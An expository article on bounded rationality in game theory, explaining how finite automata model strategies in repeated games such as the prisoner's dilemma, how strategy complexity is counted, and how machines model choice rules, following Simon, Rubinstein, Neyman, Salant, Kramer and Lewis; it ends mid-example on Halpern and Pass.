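# Bounded Rationality Modelled by Computing Machines: How the Complexity of Strategies Limits Choice in Games

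## Bounded rationality and strategies written as machines

Bounded rationality is the idea that people and organisations make decisions with limited information, memory and ability to calculate. Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome also depends on what the others do, has mostly left these limits out. A player's strategy is a complete plan that fixes an action after every possible history of the game, and game theorists usually assume that a player can use any strategy, however complicated, and can find the best one. Since the 1980s, some game theorists and computer scientists have instead made each player act through a computing machine, which may be a very simple device with a few internal states or a full computer program. The machine's complexity measures how complicated the player's strategy is. Researchers can then work out which results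 of game theory still hold when complicated strategies are unavailable or penalised.

### Simon's complaint and Rubinstein's narrower model

The objection behind this work predates the use of machines to model strategies. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the relevant facts, has a stable ranking of outcomes and can calculate which available action leads to the best one. Simon wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity, and that human attempts at rationality are at best a crude approximation to what game-theoretic models require. One of his examples was chess, where eight moves by each side from a position in the middle of a game allow about 10^24 legal lines of play.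 Simon tried two such positions with a search that looked only for a clearly won position and dropped a move once it found a good reply by the opponent, and he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each.

Simon later distinguished substantive rationality, which concerns whether a choice suits the chooser's goals, from procedural rationality, which concerns whether the chooser deliberated sensibly (*From substantive to procedural rationality*, 1976). In *On How to Decide What to Do* (1978), he observed that economists had traditionally studied what people decide and neglected how they decide it.

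The economist Ariel Rubinstein took up a small part of this programme. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) argued that decision procedures are hard to fit into formal models and that no single natural theory describes them. Economists could therefore either wait for a satisfactory account of human decision-making or study somewhat artificial models of particular elements of it. Rubinstein took the second course and modelled players who want a rule of behaviour that earns well and is also simple to operate. He left aside the difficulty of working out which rule is best. *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) gives some reasons why a player might value simplicity: a complex plan is more likely to break down, is harder to learn, and may take longer to carry out.

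Simon was not persuaded, and in a letter of December 1996, which Rubinstein printed in the 1998 book, he complained that the models had almost no empirical support: "Facts do not come from the armchair, but from careful observation and experimentation." He thought economists already had plenty of models but lacked the evidence to tell which were worth building. Rubinstein answered that he did not mean his models to predict behaviour or guide decisions. He meant them to clarify the logic of considerations that people recognise from their own reasoning, much as a philosopher clarifies a concept without running experiments. He conceded that departures from full rationality need some basis in observation. A theorem can prove that cooperation fails when players prefer to use less memory, but it takes separate evidence to show that people or firms fail to cooperate for that reason.

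### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

Most of the work concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each cell below gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 plays D | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. It earns 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. A best reply is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against given strategies of the opponents, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best reply to the others. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both to defect, which leaves each player with 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

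In a repeated game, the same players play such a one-shot game (the stage game) many times and see each other's past actions. Much depends on whether they expect a last round. If both know they will play exactly T rounds and add up their payoffs, both defect in round T because there is no future to protect. Nothing done in round T − 1 can then change what happens in round T, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. A direct argument shows that the players do not cooperate in any Nash equilibrium, even one that relies on threats they would be unlikely to carry out. In the last round in which either player would cooperate, that player could instead defect and gain 1, then keep defecting and earn at least the 1 per round they would have got anyway. The conclusion holds for any finite number of rounds. In his survey *Cooperation,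 Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman, one of the field's founders, contrasts this result with the laboratory finding that real players achieve some cooperation in such games.

An infinitely repeated game has no last round from which backward induction could start. Rubinstein recommends it as a model even of relationships that will end, as long as the players do not take the end into account in their reasoning. The simplest way to value an endless stream of payoffs is the long-run average, which is the limit of the average payoff over the first T rounds as T grows. A gain in any finite number of rounds does not change this average. The main alternative is discounting, which gives each round's payoff a little less weight than the one before.

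The central result about infinitely repeated games is the folk theorem: every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least their security level is an equilibrium pair. A pair is feasible if it is a weighted average of the pairs in the table. A player's security level is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who replies optimally. In some games it depends on whether the others may randomise. In the prisoner's dilemma the security level is 1, because a player can get no more than 1 against an opponent who always defects, and never gets less than 1 by always defecting.

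The proof has the players agree on a cycle of actions with the right average payoffs, and each threatens to defect for ever if the other departs from it. Take a cycle of four rounds in which both cooperate three times and then player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. Player 1 averages (3 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3.25 and player 2 averages (3 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 2.25. Player 2 gets 0 in every fourth round but still follows the cycle, because departing from it would bring a few points once and at most 1 per round from then on. Hernández and Solan draw the whole set of payoffs that the theorem allows in this game in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2014). It is a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1).

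So the standard theory allows only defection when the players know when the game will end, and almost any outcome when the game has no end. Both results have led theorists to study limits on the complexity of strategies. Some hoped these limits would make cooperation possible in the finite game, and others hoped they would reduce the number of equilibria in the infinite game.

### How many strategies there are

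Both results also rest on a very large set of strategies. Consider a plan that responds to the opponent's past moves in a prisoner's dilemma of T rounds. It must provide for one situation before round 1, two before round 2 (the opponent cooperated or defected), four before round 3, and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1 situations. The plan picks one of two actions in each, so there are 2^(2^T − 1) different plans. That is 2^7 = 128 plans for three rounds and 2^1023, or about 10^308, for ten. Neyman remarks that for a hundred rounds, the number of strategies written in decimal form would have more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

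These figures undercount strategies in the full sense, which also specify what to do after each of the player's own past moves. Three rounds then give 21 situations and 2^21 = 2,097,152 strategies. Many of these differ only in what they prescribe after moves that the strategy itself never makes, so they produce the same play against every opponent. Neyman treats each group of equivalent strategies as one "reduced" strategy, which leaves 128.

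To prove that a set of strategies is an equilibrium, a theorist has to show that no player can do better by switching to one of these plans. Nearly all of the plans are lists of unrelated instructions that nobody could learn or even write out, but a few are easy to state. "Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move" covers every situation in a game of any length in nine words. Theorists need a way of describing strategies that makes a rule like this small and an arbitrary list of instructions large.

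### Strategies as finite automata

A finite automaton, or Moore machine, does this. For a player in a repeated game it consists of

- a finite set of states, Q;
- an initial state, q₀, in which the machine starts;
- an action function, f, which assigns an action to each state;
- a transition function, τ, which gives the next state for every combination of a current state and an action of the opponent.

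In round 1 the machine is in state q₀ and plays f(q₀). If the opponent plays a, the machine moves to state τ(q₀, a) and in round 2 plays the action belonging to that state. Play continues in this way forever. The current state is the machine's only record of past play. A machine's size is its number of states, and a strategy's size is that of the smallest machine that plays it. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls the states "states of mind" and the machine an abstract description of how a player arrives at an action.

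Four machines for the prisoner's dilemma turn up again and again.

- Always cooperate has one state, which plays C. Whatever the opponent does, the machine stays there.
- Tit for tat has two states, one playing C and one playing D, and starts in the C state. After the opponent cooperates it goes to the C state, and after the opponent defects it goes to the D state, so that it copies the opponent's last move.
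- The grim strategy has the same two states and the same start. It stays in the C state as long as the opponent cooperates. One defection sends it to the D state, and no transition leads out again.
- "Punish for three rounds, then forgive" has four states. The machine starts in a state that plays C and leaves it only when the opponent defects. It then passes through three states that play D, one per round, whatever the opponent does meanwhile, and returns to the start. Fewer than four states will not do, because the machine has to distinguish three, two, one and no remaining rounds of punishment.

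Suppose that an opponent cooperates in every round except the second. The machines then play as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Opponent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | 22 |
| Tit for tat | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | 19 |
| Grim | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | 7 |
| Punish three, forgive | C | C | D | D | D | C | C | 13 |

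An opponent who had cooperated throughout would have collected 21 against any of the four, so the single defection gives a higher total only against the machine that always cooperates. Defecting during the punishment would raise the opponent's total to 12 against grim and 16 against the forgiving machine, both still well below 21.

When both players use machines, the machines determine every move. Rubinstein pairs the forgiving machine with a two-state machine that plays C until its opponent cooperates, then plays D until its opponent defects, and then goes back to C.

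| Round | Forgiving machine's state | Two-state machine's state | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperating | C state | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | cooperating | D state | C, D | 0, 4 |
| 3 | punishing, first round | D state | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | punishing, second round | C state | D, C | 4, 0 |
| 5 | punishing, third round | C state | D, C | 4, 0 |
| 6 | cooperating | C state | C, C | 3, 3 |

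In round 6 both machines return to their starting states, so the same five rounds repeat forever. The long-run averages are 12/5 = 2.4 for the forgiving machine and 8/5 = 1.6 for the other. Any two finite automata eventually enter a cycle. The current pair of states determines all later play, and machines with m₁ and m₂ states have only m₁ × m₂ possible pairs, so some pair must recur. The long-run average therefore always exists and equals the average over the cycle.

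A machine that takes only the opponent's actions as input does not specify what to do after the player's own mistake. This does not matter for Nash equilibrium, but theorists who want to test behaviour after mistakes let the transition function depend on both players' actions.

Finite automata cannot play every strategy. Rubinstein's example ignores the opponent and plays C, D, then C, D, D, then C, D, D, D, with one more defection each time. Against an opponent who always cooperates, a machine with n states trying to play it would have to enter some state twice during a run of more than n defections. From then on it would repeat the same loop of defecting states and never cooperate again. A short computer program with a counter can play this strategy, which is one reason some theorists replace automata with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program with unlimited memory.

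Restricting players to finite automata, with no further condition, hardly changes the theory. The folk theorem's construction needs only one state for each round of the cycle and one more for permanent defection, so the four-round example above takes machines with five states. Rubinstein pointed out in 1986 that in the prisoner's dilemma, every payoff above the security level that a repeating cycle can produce remains an equilibrium payoff, even if players may switch to strategies that no finite machine could carry out. Complexity affects the outcome only if it is limited or players prefer simpler machines.

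### Limiting the machine, charging for it, and finding it

Rubinstein credits the game theorist Robert Aumann with suggesting, in *Survey of repeated games* (1981), that automata be used in repeated games. He also mentions earlier unpublished notes by Marschak and McGuire on automata as a model of bounded rationality in economics. *Limits of correlation* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) describes automata as one of the two most common models of bounded complexity in repeated games. The other is bounded recall, in which a strategy can depend only on the last m rounds.

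Aumann's suggestion led to two ways of making complexity matter. Both produce a machine game, in which the players choose machines once, at the start, and the machines then play for them. In a 1985 paper, Neyman limited the number of states a player's automaton may have, but gave players no reason to prefer fewer states within that limit. He used this model to show how cooperation can arise in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. In 1986, Rubinstein let players choose a finite automaton of any size but assumed they prefer fewer states, and showed that this sharply shrinks the set of equilibria. Their preferences are lexicographic, meaning that payoff comes first and the number of states only breaks ties. Hernández and Solan, who sort the literature along these lines, point out that such a player would move to a vastly larger machine for one extra cent. In their own model, they subtract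 a fixed amount per state from the player's average payoff, so a small gain may not justify a large machine.

A simple game from Rubinstein's 1998 book illustrates both the cap and the cost. Two players have T rounds, and in each round both choose whether to stop or continue. If both continue, each gets 3 and the game goes on. The game ends when either player stops. A player who stops alone gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if both stop, each gets 1. When the players have no computational limits, backward induction applies, as in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium outcome is that both stop in the first round. When machines play, a machine that stops in round t needs t states to count the rounds, while one that never stops needs only one state.

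Let T be 100, and suppose that both players choose the machine that never stops. A player can then gain only by stopping in round 100, which yields 5 in that round instead of 3. If the number of states is capped, never stopping is an equilibrium exactly when the cap is 99 or lower, because no machine can then count to round 100. If each state instead lowers a player's payoff by a fixed amount, stopping in round 100 gains 2 but takes 99 more states, so never stopping is an equilibrium if that amount is at least 2/99, or about 0.02. Stopping at once is an equilibrium in every case. Rubinstein doubted that this explains why people keep going in such games. He expected them to continue even if they had all the time and talent needed to analyse the situation, because proof by induction is not part of ordinary human reasoning.

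A cap on the number of states and a cost for each state also affect threats differently. When two grim machines meet, both cooperate forever and neither enters its punishing state. A player whose cap leaves room for that state loses nothing by keeping it. But if each state carries even a small cost, each player does better without the punishing state, and dropping it removes the threat that sustained cooperation.

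Neither device accounts for the work of choosing the machine. A player in a machine game still has to find a best reply among all the machines allowed, and Rubinstein acknowledges that this is in some sense harder than the standard problem, since the player must weigh complexity as well as payoff. He does not find this odd, because he thinks people often calculate elaborately about the instructions they give to agents of limited ability, who may be their own later selves. This defence suits a head office that drafts rules for its clerks better than it suits a person who must work out a plan and carry it out with the same mind. How much computation it takes to find a good machine, and whether any program could find one against every opponent, are separate questions.

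## Counting states: how complex a strategy is

An automaton that plays a strategy may have more states than it needs, so its size does not measure the strategy's complexity. In *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, Kalai and Stanford (1988) defined a strategy's complexity as the number of different strategies it leaves for the rest of the game, counted across all possible histories. They observed that this equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that plays the strategy.

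### Merging histories that have the same future

After any history in which the player has followed a strategy, the strategy's continuation is everything it prescribes from then on, for every way the opponent might behave. Different histories often share a continuation. For example, the grim strategy prescribes the same future play after three rounds of mutual cooperation as after thirty. Neyman states the theorem that, for machines that read only the opponent's moves, the smallest automaton that plays a strategy has exactly as many states as the strategy has distinct continuations.

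An automaton needs at least one state for each distinct continuation of the strategy it plays. Its current state determines how it will respond to any later play, so two histories that leave it in the same state must have the same continuation.

An automaton needs no more states than the strategy has distinct continuations, because we can build one whose states are those continuations. It starts in the strategy itself, which is the continuation after the empty history. In each state it plays the first action the continuation prescribes, and after the opponent's move it goes to the continuation that remains. Histories with the same continuation can share a state because they still have the same continuation after the opponent adds the same move to each.

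Tit for tat can be written with more states than it needs. One version uses four states, CC, CD, DC and DD, to record the opponent's last two moves, with the later move written second. The machine starts in CC and plays C in CC and DC, and D in CD and DD. From either CC or DC, it moves to CC if the opponent cooperates and to CD if the opponent defects. Since CC and DC also play the same move, they can be merged without changing the strategy. CD and DD can be merged for the same reason, which leaves the usual two-state machine. It cannot be reduced further, because one state plays C and the other plays D.

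Grim also has two continuations: grim itself as long as the opponent has never defected, and permanent defection afterwards. The rule "defect if the opponent has defected more often than cooperated, and otherwise cooperate" has infinitely many continuations, so no finite automaton can play it. If the opponent's cooperations outnumber the defections by five, it takes six defections in a row before the rule calls for a defection. If they outnumber them by six, it takes seven. Every lead gives a different continuation, and the lead can grow without limit. A short computer program can play this strategy with a counter that goes up by one at each cooperation and down by one at each defection.

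The difficulty disappears when the game has a fixed length. For 100 rounds, a counter that runs from −50 to 50 and stays at either end once it gets there makes no error before the game ends, so 101 states are enough.

### How many automata there are

A player limited to m states can choose from only finitely many machines. In a game with two actions, each state specifies one of the two actions and has two transitions, one for each move the opponent can make. Each transition can lead to any of the m states, so with a fixed initial state there are 2^m × m^(2m) labelled automata.

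| States | Labelled automata |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 5,832 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 312,500,000 |

These are totals of machines, and many machines play the same strategy. Of the 64 two-state machines, 32 play the same action in both states and another eight never leave the initial state, so these 40 either always cooperate or always defect. The other 24 each play a different strategy, which makes 26 strategies in all. For larger m, renaming the states also gives different machines that play the same strategy. Leaving out duplicates does not change the general rate of growth, which Neyman gives as an exponential function of m log m.

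The rate matters because proofs about limited players often have to hold for every machine on the list at once. In the game of matching pennies, one player chooses heads or tails and the other tries to guess the choice. Suppose the first player wants a fixed sequence of 1,000 choices that no machine with five states can guess well, and picks the sequence by tossing a fair coin. Any one machine guesses each toss correctly with probability 1/2, and the chance that it gets 600 or more right is at most e^(−20), or about two in a billion. The chance that at least one of the 312.5 million machines does so is at most 312.5 million times that, or about 0.64. Since this is less than 1, there must be a sequence for which every machine guesses fewer than 600 choices correctly.

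With six states there are about 139 billion machines. The same calculation fails for 1,000 choices, but 1,300 are enough to keep every machine below 60 per cent. In Neyman's general version of the argument, the number of m-state machines grows exponentially with m log m, while the chance that a given machine does well shrinks exponentially with the length n of the sequence, so a suitable sequence exists whenever m log m is small compared with n. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, uses the count to bound the size of a machine that can identify from its opponent's moves which m-state machine it is facing.

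### Recall, mistakes and randomness

In the bounded recall model, a strategy depends only on the last m rounds. Neyman notes that some theorists let the player consult only the opponents' recent actions, while others include the player's own. The difference matters for grim. If the opponent defected once, more than m rounds ago, a player who recalls only the opponent's moves sees only cooperation and has no reason to keep punishing. A player who also recalls their own moves needs just one round of recall, because grim defects whenever either player defected in the previous round.

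When a strategy recalls every player's actions, an automaton can use the last m rounds as its state, so it needs at most |A|^m states, where |A| is the number of combinations of actions in one round. In the prisoner's dilemma |A| is 4, so recalling one round takes at most 4 states, three rounds at most 64, and ten rounds about a million. With three players who each have two actions, |A| is 8, and a strategy that recalls three rounds is a table of 8³ = 512 entries. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2019) rewrites such tables as automata to make the strategies understandable to people.

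There is no such bound in the other direction, since a strategy that a small automaton can play may need unlimited recall. Ben-Porath's example starts by cooperating. If the opponent defects in round 1, the player defects forever. If the opponent first defects in a later round, the player defects until the opponent cooperates, and then plays as though the game had just started. Ben-Porath gives the size of this strategy as three, but it has four continuations: a fresh start, cooperation after a first round in which the opponent cooperated, temporary punishment and permanent punishment.

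An opponent might defect from round 1 onwards, or cooperate once and defect from round 2 onwards. After enough rounds, the last m are identical in both cases, with both players defecting throughout. If the opponent then cooperates, the player must forgive in one case and not in the other, which is impossible for a player who recalls only the last m rounds, however large m is. An automaton can remember one important fact from the distant past, while bounded recall keeps only the most recent rounds. Lehrer nevertheless proved results for bounded recall that resemble Ben-Porath's for automata.

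An ordinary automaton reads only the opponent's moves, so it cannot allow for its own mistakes. Suppose both players use tit for tat and player 1 defects by accident. In the next round, player 2 copies the defection while player 1 copies player 2's earlier cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and each gets an average payoff of 2 per round instead of 3. Player 1 could end this by cooperating after player 2 retaliates. But an ordinary automaton ends up in the same state whether or not its own action went wrong, so it cannot respond differently to a retaliation it provoked and an unprovoked defection.

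A full automaton's transitions depend on both players' actions, so it can respond to its own player's mistakes. Neyman points out that an ordinary automaton with m states can play an equivalent of any strategy that a full automaton with m states can play, so the choice between them does not affect Nash equilibria. It does affect subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept that requires strategies to remain best replies after every history, including those that only a mistake could produce. Kalai and Stanford count continuations after all of these histories, so their count can exceed Neyman's. For example, "always cooperate, but after defecting by mistake defect forever" has one continuation by Neyman's count and two by Kalai and Stanford's.

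With this measure they showed that, in games with discounting, players with finite machines can come arbitrarily close to the payoffs of any subgame perfect equilibrium, provided we allow strategies from which a player could gain a very small amount by departing. They also found that in most two-player games, the two strategies in any equilibrium they call discount robust are equally complex.

Machines may also randomise. A mixed-action automaton attaches a probability to each action in each state, so it needs only one state to toss a fair coin in every round. No lottery over ordinary finite automata can reproduce this, because against an opponent who always cooperates, every such automaton ends up repeating a cycle, whereas a series of coin tosses almost surely never does. A second type of random machine has a fixed action in each state and draws the next state at random. It can toss the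 coin with two states, one for each action, if its starting state is also random.

Randomness can save many states. An ordinary automaton needs 101 states to do one thing for exactly 100 rounds and another forever after, because it uses 100 states to count the rounds and one for the new behaviour. A machine that leaves its first state with probability 1/100 in each round switches after 100 rounds on average and needs only two states. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) uses a two-state machine of this kind, which plays one mixed action for a random time and then another forever. In a class of games where play can reach a final situation with a fixed payoff, such machines come as close as desired to the best result against an opponent who never changes behaviour.

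Some theorists have modelled players as perceptrons, the simplest artificial neural networks. A perceptron multiplies several numbers that describe the past by fixed weights, adds the results, and chooses an action according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. Perceptrons and finite automata can each play some strategies that the other cannot. Suppose a perceptron's inputs are the numbers of times the opponent has cooperated and defected. With a weight of −1 for cooperations, +1 for defections and a threshold of 0, it defects exactly when defections are in the majority, which no finite automaton can do. But a perceptron with these inputs cannot play tit for tat, which requires different actions after a cooperation followed by a defection and after a defection followed by a cooperation, because both histories give the same two counts.

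### What a count of states leaves out

In *Complexity Considerations in Repeated Games*, a chapter of his 1998 book, Rubinstein calls counting states "a naive approach" and warns that the analysis is sensitive to the measure of complexity used. He considers this sensitivity a merit of the model, because the measure should express whatever the player finds difficult, which may differ from one situation to another.

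Counting states leaves out the effort of carrying out the transitions. "Alternate between C and D" has two states, just like tit for tat, but a player can follow it without looking at the opponent, while tit for tat requires attention in every round. The measure can reflect this difference by including transitions, as Banks and Sundaram did in 1990. Muto (2014), in *Strategic complexity in repeated extensive games*, adds a strategy's responsiveness to information within a single round. Counting only states is still common, and Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, penalize players for states alone. In all such models the penalty for a machine is the same whether play takes it through one state or all of them, although the work a real computer does usually depends on its input.

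The count also depends on the type of machine. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, a survey of games that engineers use to design automatic controllers, argues that the usual notion of a simple strategy partly results from how researchers represent strategies. Most work in that field uses Mealy machines, which choose an action from the current state and the latest input. If the input is the opponent's last move, and the machine treats round 1 as if the opponent had just cooperated, tit for tat needs only one state, because it just repeats the input. Grim still needs two states, although the two strategies are equally complex as Moore machines.

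Ranking strategies by program length would give yet another order. A machine that counts 1,024 rounds has as many states as one that follows 1,024 unrelated instructions, but a programmer can write the counter in a few lines that use ten bits of memory.

The choice of complexity measure matters more for some results than for others. Ben-Porath's main theorem concerns how much larger a player's machine must be to exploit an opponent's when both machines are large. He showed that the theorem also holds for any measure close enough to the number of states. Roughly, a strategy of complexity n under either measure must have complexity at most g(n) under the other, where log g(n) grows no faster than some power of log n. Counting actions and transitions as well as states easily meets this condition, since a machine with m states has m actions and 2m transitions. Results that depend on a player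 dropping a single state for a tiny gain are not robust in this way, because a small change in the measure can change which machine is simpler.

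## One decision-maker: choice rules and preferences as machines

A machine can also represent a person choosing among alternatives without an opponent. It then reads a series of alternatives instead of another player's moves. A choice rule specifies which alternative the person picks from each set. The rule maximises a preference ordering if the person always picks the available alternative that comes highest in a single ranking of all the alternatives. Economists call such a rule rational, whatever the ranking is.

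Some choice rules do not match any ranking of the alternatives. If a diner picks fish from a menu of fish, beef and soup, but beef from a menu of fish and beef, a matching ranking would have to place fish above beef and beef above fish. A rule matches some ranking exactly when removing an alternative that the person did not pick never changes the choice.

### Choosing from a list

People often see options one after another, and the order can affect what they choose. An internal American Airlines study in 1981 found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53 per cent of the time. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, begins with this case and models the chooser as an automaton that reads a list one item at a time. After each item, the automaton either stops and chooses or moves to a state and reads on, and it must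 choose when the list ends. The automaton is a Mealy machine, so its states only have to record what matters about earlier items, not the current item.

A traveller ranks four flights from 4 (best) down to 1. An automaton that always finds the best flight on the list needs three states: the starting state, "the best so far is 2" and "the best so far is 3". When it reads a flight better than the best so far, it moves to that flight's state, and otherwise it stays where it is. Flight 4 needs no state because the automaton stops there. Flight 1 needs none either, because no later flight can be worse.

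Simon's alternative to maximising was satisficing, which means taking the first item that is good enough, or the last item if none is. If flights 3 and 4 are good enough, the automaton needs only one state. The two automata behave as follows on the list 2, 1, 3, 4.

| Flight read | Maximiser's state | Maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | start | records 2 | reads on |
| 1 | best so far is 2 | reads on | reads on |
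| 3 | best so far is 2 | records 3 | stops and chooses 3 |
| 4 | best so far is 3 | stops and chooses 4 | |

If the list ended after its second flight, the maximiser would choose flight 2 and the satisficer flight 1. If flight 4 came first, both would choose it immediately.

Satisficing takes one state however many alternatives there are, and Salant shows that every one-state automaton satisfices. Maximising a strict ranking of N alternatives takes exactly N − 1 states. The automaton can stop at the first item only if that item is the best, because otherwise the best may still come. Two different first items also cannot lead to the same state. If they did, and the worst alternative came next and ended the list, the automaton would have to choose between them with no record of which it had read. So each of the N − 1 alternatives below the best needs its own state, and the starting state can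 serve for the worst. With 400 possible flights, a maximiser needs 399 states.

Salant's first theorem is that any rule with fewer than N − 1 states must be sensitive to order. Suppose a rule picks the same item from every pair, in either order. At most one item can make the automaton stop when it comes first in a list, because if two items did, the automaton would always choose whichever of them came first. Now suppose that two other items, a and b, lead to the same state, and that the rule picks a from the pair. The automaton must then choose a when it reads b in that state. But it would also choose a from a list that contains only b twice, where a is not available. So at least N − 1 items need separate states.

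Rules that ignore the order of the items but fit no ranking need even more states. For example, a polite guest who always takes the second-best item has to keep track of both the best and the second-best so far. A chooser with a fallback, such as last year's choice, can maximise with fewer states, because items worse than the fallback need no state.

### The best rule with few states

The theorem does not determine which order effects to expect, so Salant looks for the rule that gives the highest expected utility with a fixed number of states when the items on the list and its length are random. Suppose flight k is worth k, each item is equally likely to be any of the four flights, and the list ends after each item with probability 1/2. The best rules are then as follows.

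| States | Best rule | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop at 3 or 4 | 2.833 |
| 2 | record 3, stop at 4, ignore 1 and 2 unless they come last | 2.900 |
| 3 | maximise | 2.924 |

To find the first value, let V be the expected value when at least one more item is to come. Items 3 and 4 give their own value at once. Items 1 and 2 give theirs if the list ends there, which happens half the time, and otherwise lead back to V. So V = (3 + 4)/4 + (1/4)(1/2 + V/2) + (1/4)(2/2 + V/2), which gives V = 2.833. Since V lies between 2 and 3, the chooser is right to pass over 2 and accept 3.

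The second state adds 0.067 to the average, and the third adds only 0.024. A chooser who lost 0.05 for each state would therefore use two states and not maximise.

In the general case, Salant's second theorem shows that the best rule with K states ranks K − 1 "pivotal" alternatives exactly and satisfices among the rest, with a threshold that rises as better pivotal items appear. Such a rule favours items early in the list, because the threshold is lower there. It also favours the last item, which the chooser may accept even though they would have passed over it earlier. More choice can make the chooser worse off. For example, the one-state traveller takes flight 4 when it is the only one on the list, but takes flight 3 if that comes first. Psychologists have described such patterns as biases, but in Salant's model they are the best that a chooser with few states can do.

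The gap between maximising and satisficing depends on how complexity is measured. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) study choosers who go down a checklist of desirable properties, and find that this procedure is nearly equivalent to maximising utility. A checklist of ten yes-or-no properties can separate up to 2^10 = 1,024 levels of a ranking, while Salant's automaton would need about a thousand states for the same ranking. But the automaton reads each item once, whereas someone with a checklist has to compare all the available items on one property before going on to the next.

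### Rankings that machines cannot carry out

Salant's automata choose from a finite stock of alternatives and read each one as a single symbol. Kramer (1967), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning the Theory of Decision-Making*, allows infinitely many alternatives, so a machine with a finite alphabet must read and write names of varying length, as we write numbers with ten digits. Lewis (1981), in *Recursive Rational Choice*, restates Kramer's theorem that if a ranking has infinitely many levels, no finite automaton can carry out a rule that picks the best alternative from every finite set. The automaton may move back and forth over the list before it finishes writing the name of its choice.

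The proof uses the limit on what a finite machine can retain about a name. While the machine is elsewhere on the list, a name affects it only through a table. For each state and side in which the machine can enter the name, the table gives the state and side in which it leaves. A machine with s states allows at most (2s + 1)^(2s) tables, or 625 for two states, so infinitely many alternatives must share the same table.

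For two-item lists of these alternatives, let p(x) be the number of symbols the machine writes while over x in first place, and q(x) the number it writes while over x in second place. Because the tables are the same, neither number depends on the other item.

- The lists x, y and y, x must give the same answer, so p(x) + q(y) = p(y) + q(x). The difference between p and q is therefore the same for every alternative.
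- If x is better than both y and z, the lists x, y and x, z both give the name of x, so q(y) = q(z).

So q, and therefore p, is the same for all these alternatives except perhaps the best one. Every pair that leaves out the best one then produces an answer of the same length. But the answers include infinitely many different names, and a finite alphabet has only finitely many names of any one length.

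The theorem implies, for example, that no finite automaton can pick the largest number from every finite list of whole numbers. It does not apply if the numbers have an upper limit. Even without a limit, a short computer program can pick the largest number if it has enough memory.

Futia's 1977 work on the complexity of decision rules also used finite machines, but it did not measure complexity by counting states. Lewis (1987), in *On Turing Degrees of Walrasian Models and a General Impossibility Result*, notes that Futia's measure came from Krohn–Rhodes theory, a branch of algebra that breaks every finite machine down into layers of elementary ones. Some layers permute their states, and the measure counts how many of these layers a machine needs. Salant's maximiser needs none, however many alternatives there are, because each item either replaces the best one found so far or leaves it unchanged.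 A machine that tracks whether an item has appeared an odd or even number of times has only two states but needs one such layer.

Lewis asked whether a Turing machine could choose rationally when the alternatives form a continuum, such as the quantities of goods a consumer might buy. A program can represent an arbitrary quantity only by another program that approximates it ever more closely. The theorem in *Recursive Rational Choice* assumes a closed, bounded and convex set of bundles, menus whose membership a program can decide, a preference that a program can express as scores, and an infinite series of menus that are all different from some point on. Lewis concluded that programs can then list the menus and the choices, but that no program can decide in every case whether a given choice belongs to a given menu.

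The difficulty is recognising a number from a program that approximates it. Suppose a chooser wants the larger of two amounts, and each comes as a program that prints its digits. If the amounts are equal, the chooser will compare digits forever, and no other method works in every case. A chooser willing to lose up to a millionth can avoid the problem by computing both amounts closely enough and taking the larger approximation.

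Lewis returned to the subject in *On effectively computable realizations of choice functions* (1985). The 1987 paper rates the task as at least as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input, which is harder than deciding whether it halts on one. It also presents Kramer's theorem as a special case, but the two obstacles are different. Finite automata fail to choose the largest whole number on a list only because their memory is finite, and a Turing machine can do it easily.

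Even a choice rule that a program can carry out may take too long to run. A shopper considering 30 indivisible goods has over a billion possible baskets, and no known method quickly finds the best affordable one for every set of prices and values. *Complexity and economics* (2011) objects that such results start from an explicit utility function, while consumer theory assumes only that some utility function fits the consumer's choices. If any utility function fits them, then one that is easy to maximise in every budget set also fits. Purchases alone therefore cannot show that a consumer has solved an intractable problem, although a shopper whose actual preferences pose such a problem still has to solve it.

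### When the cost is part of the preference

All of these models start with a preference and use a machine to carry it out, exactly or approximately. The preference can instead depend on the computing required. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) let utility depend on the complexity of the chosen machine as well as on the action it produces, and they use this to explain why people give too much weight to the first evidence they hear. In their example, a fact is true or false with equal probability, and the agent receives signals about it but loses a little utility for each one it absorbs.

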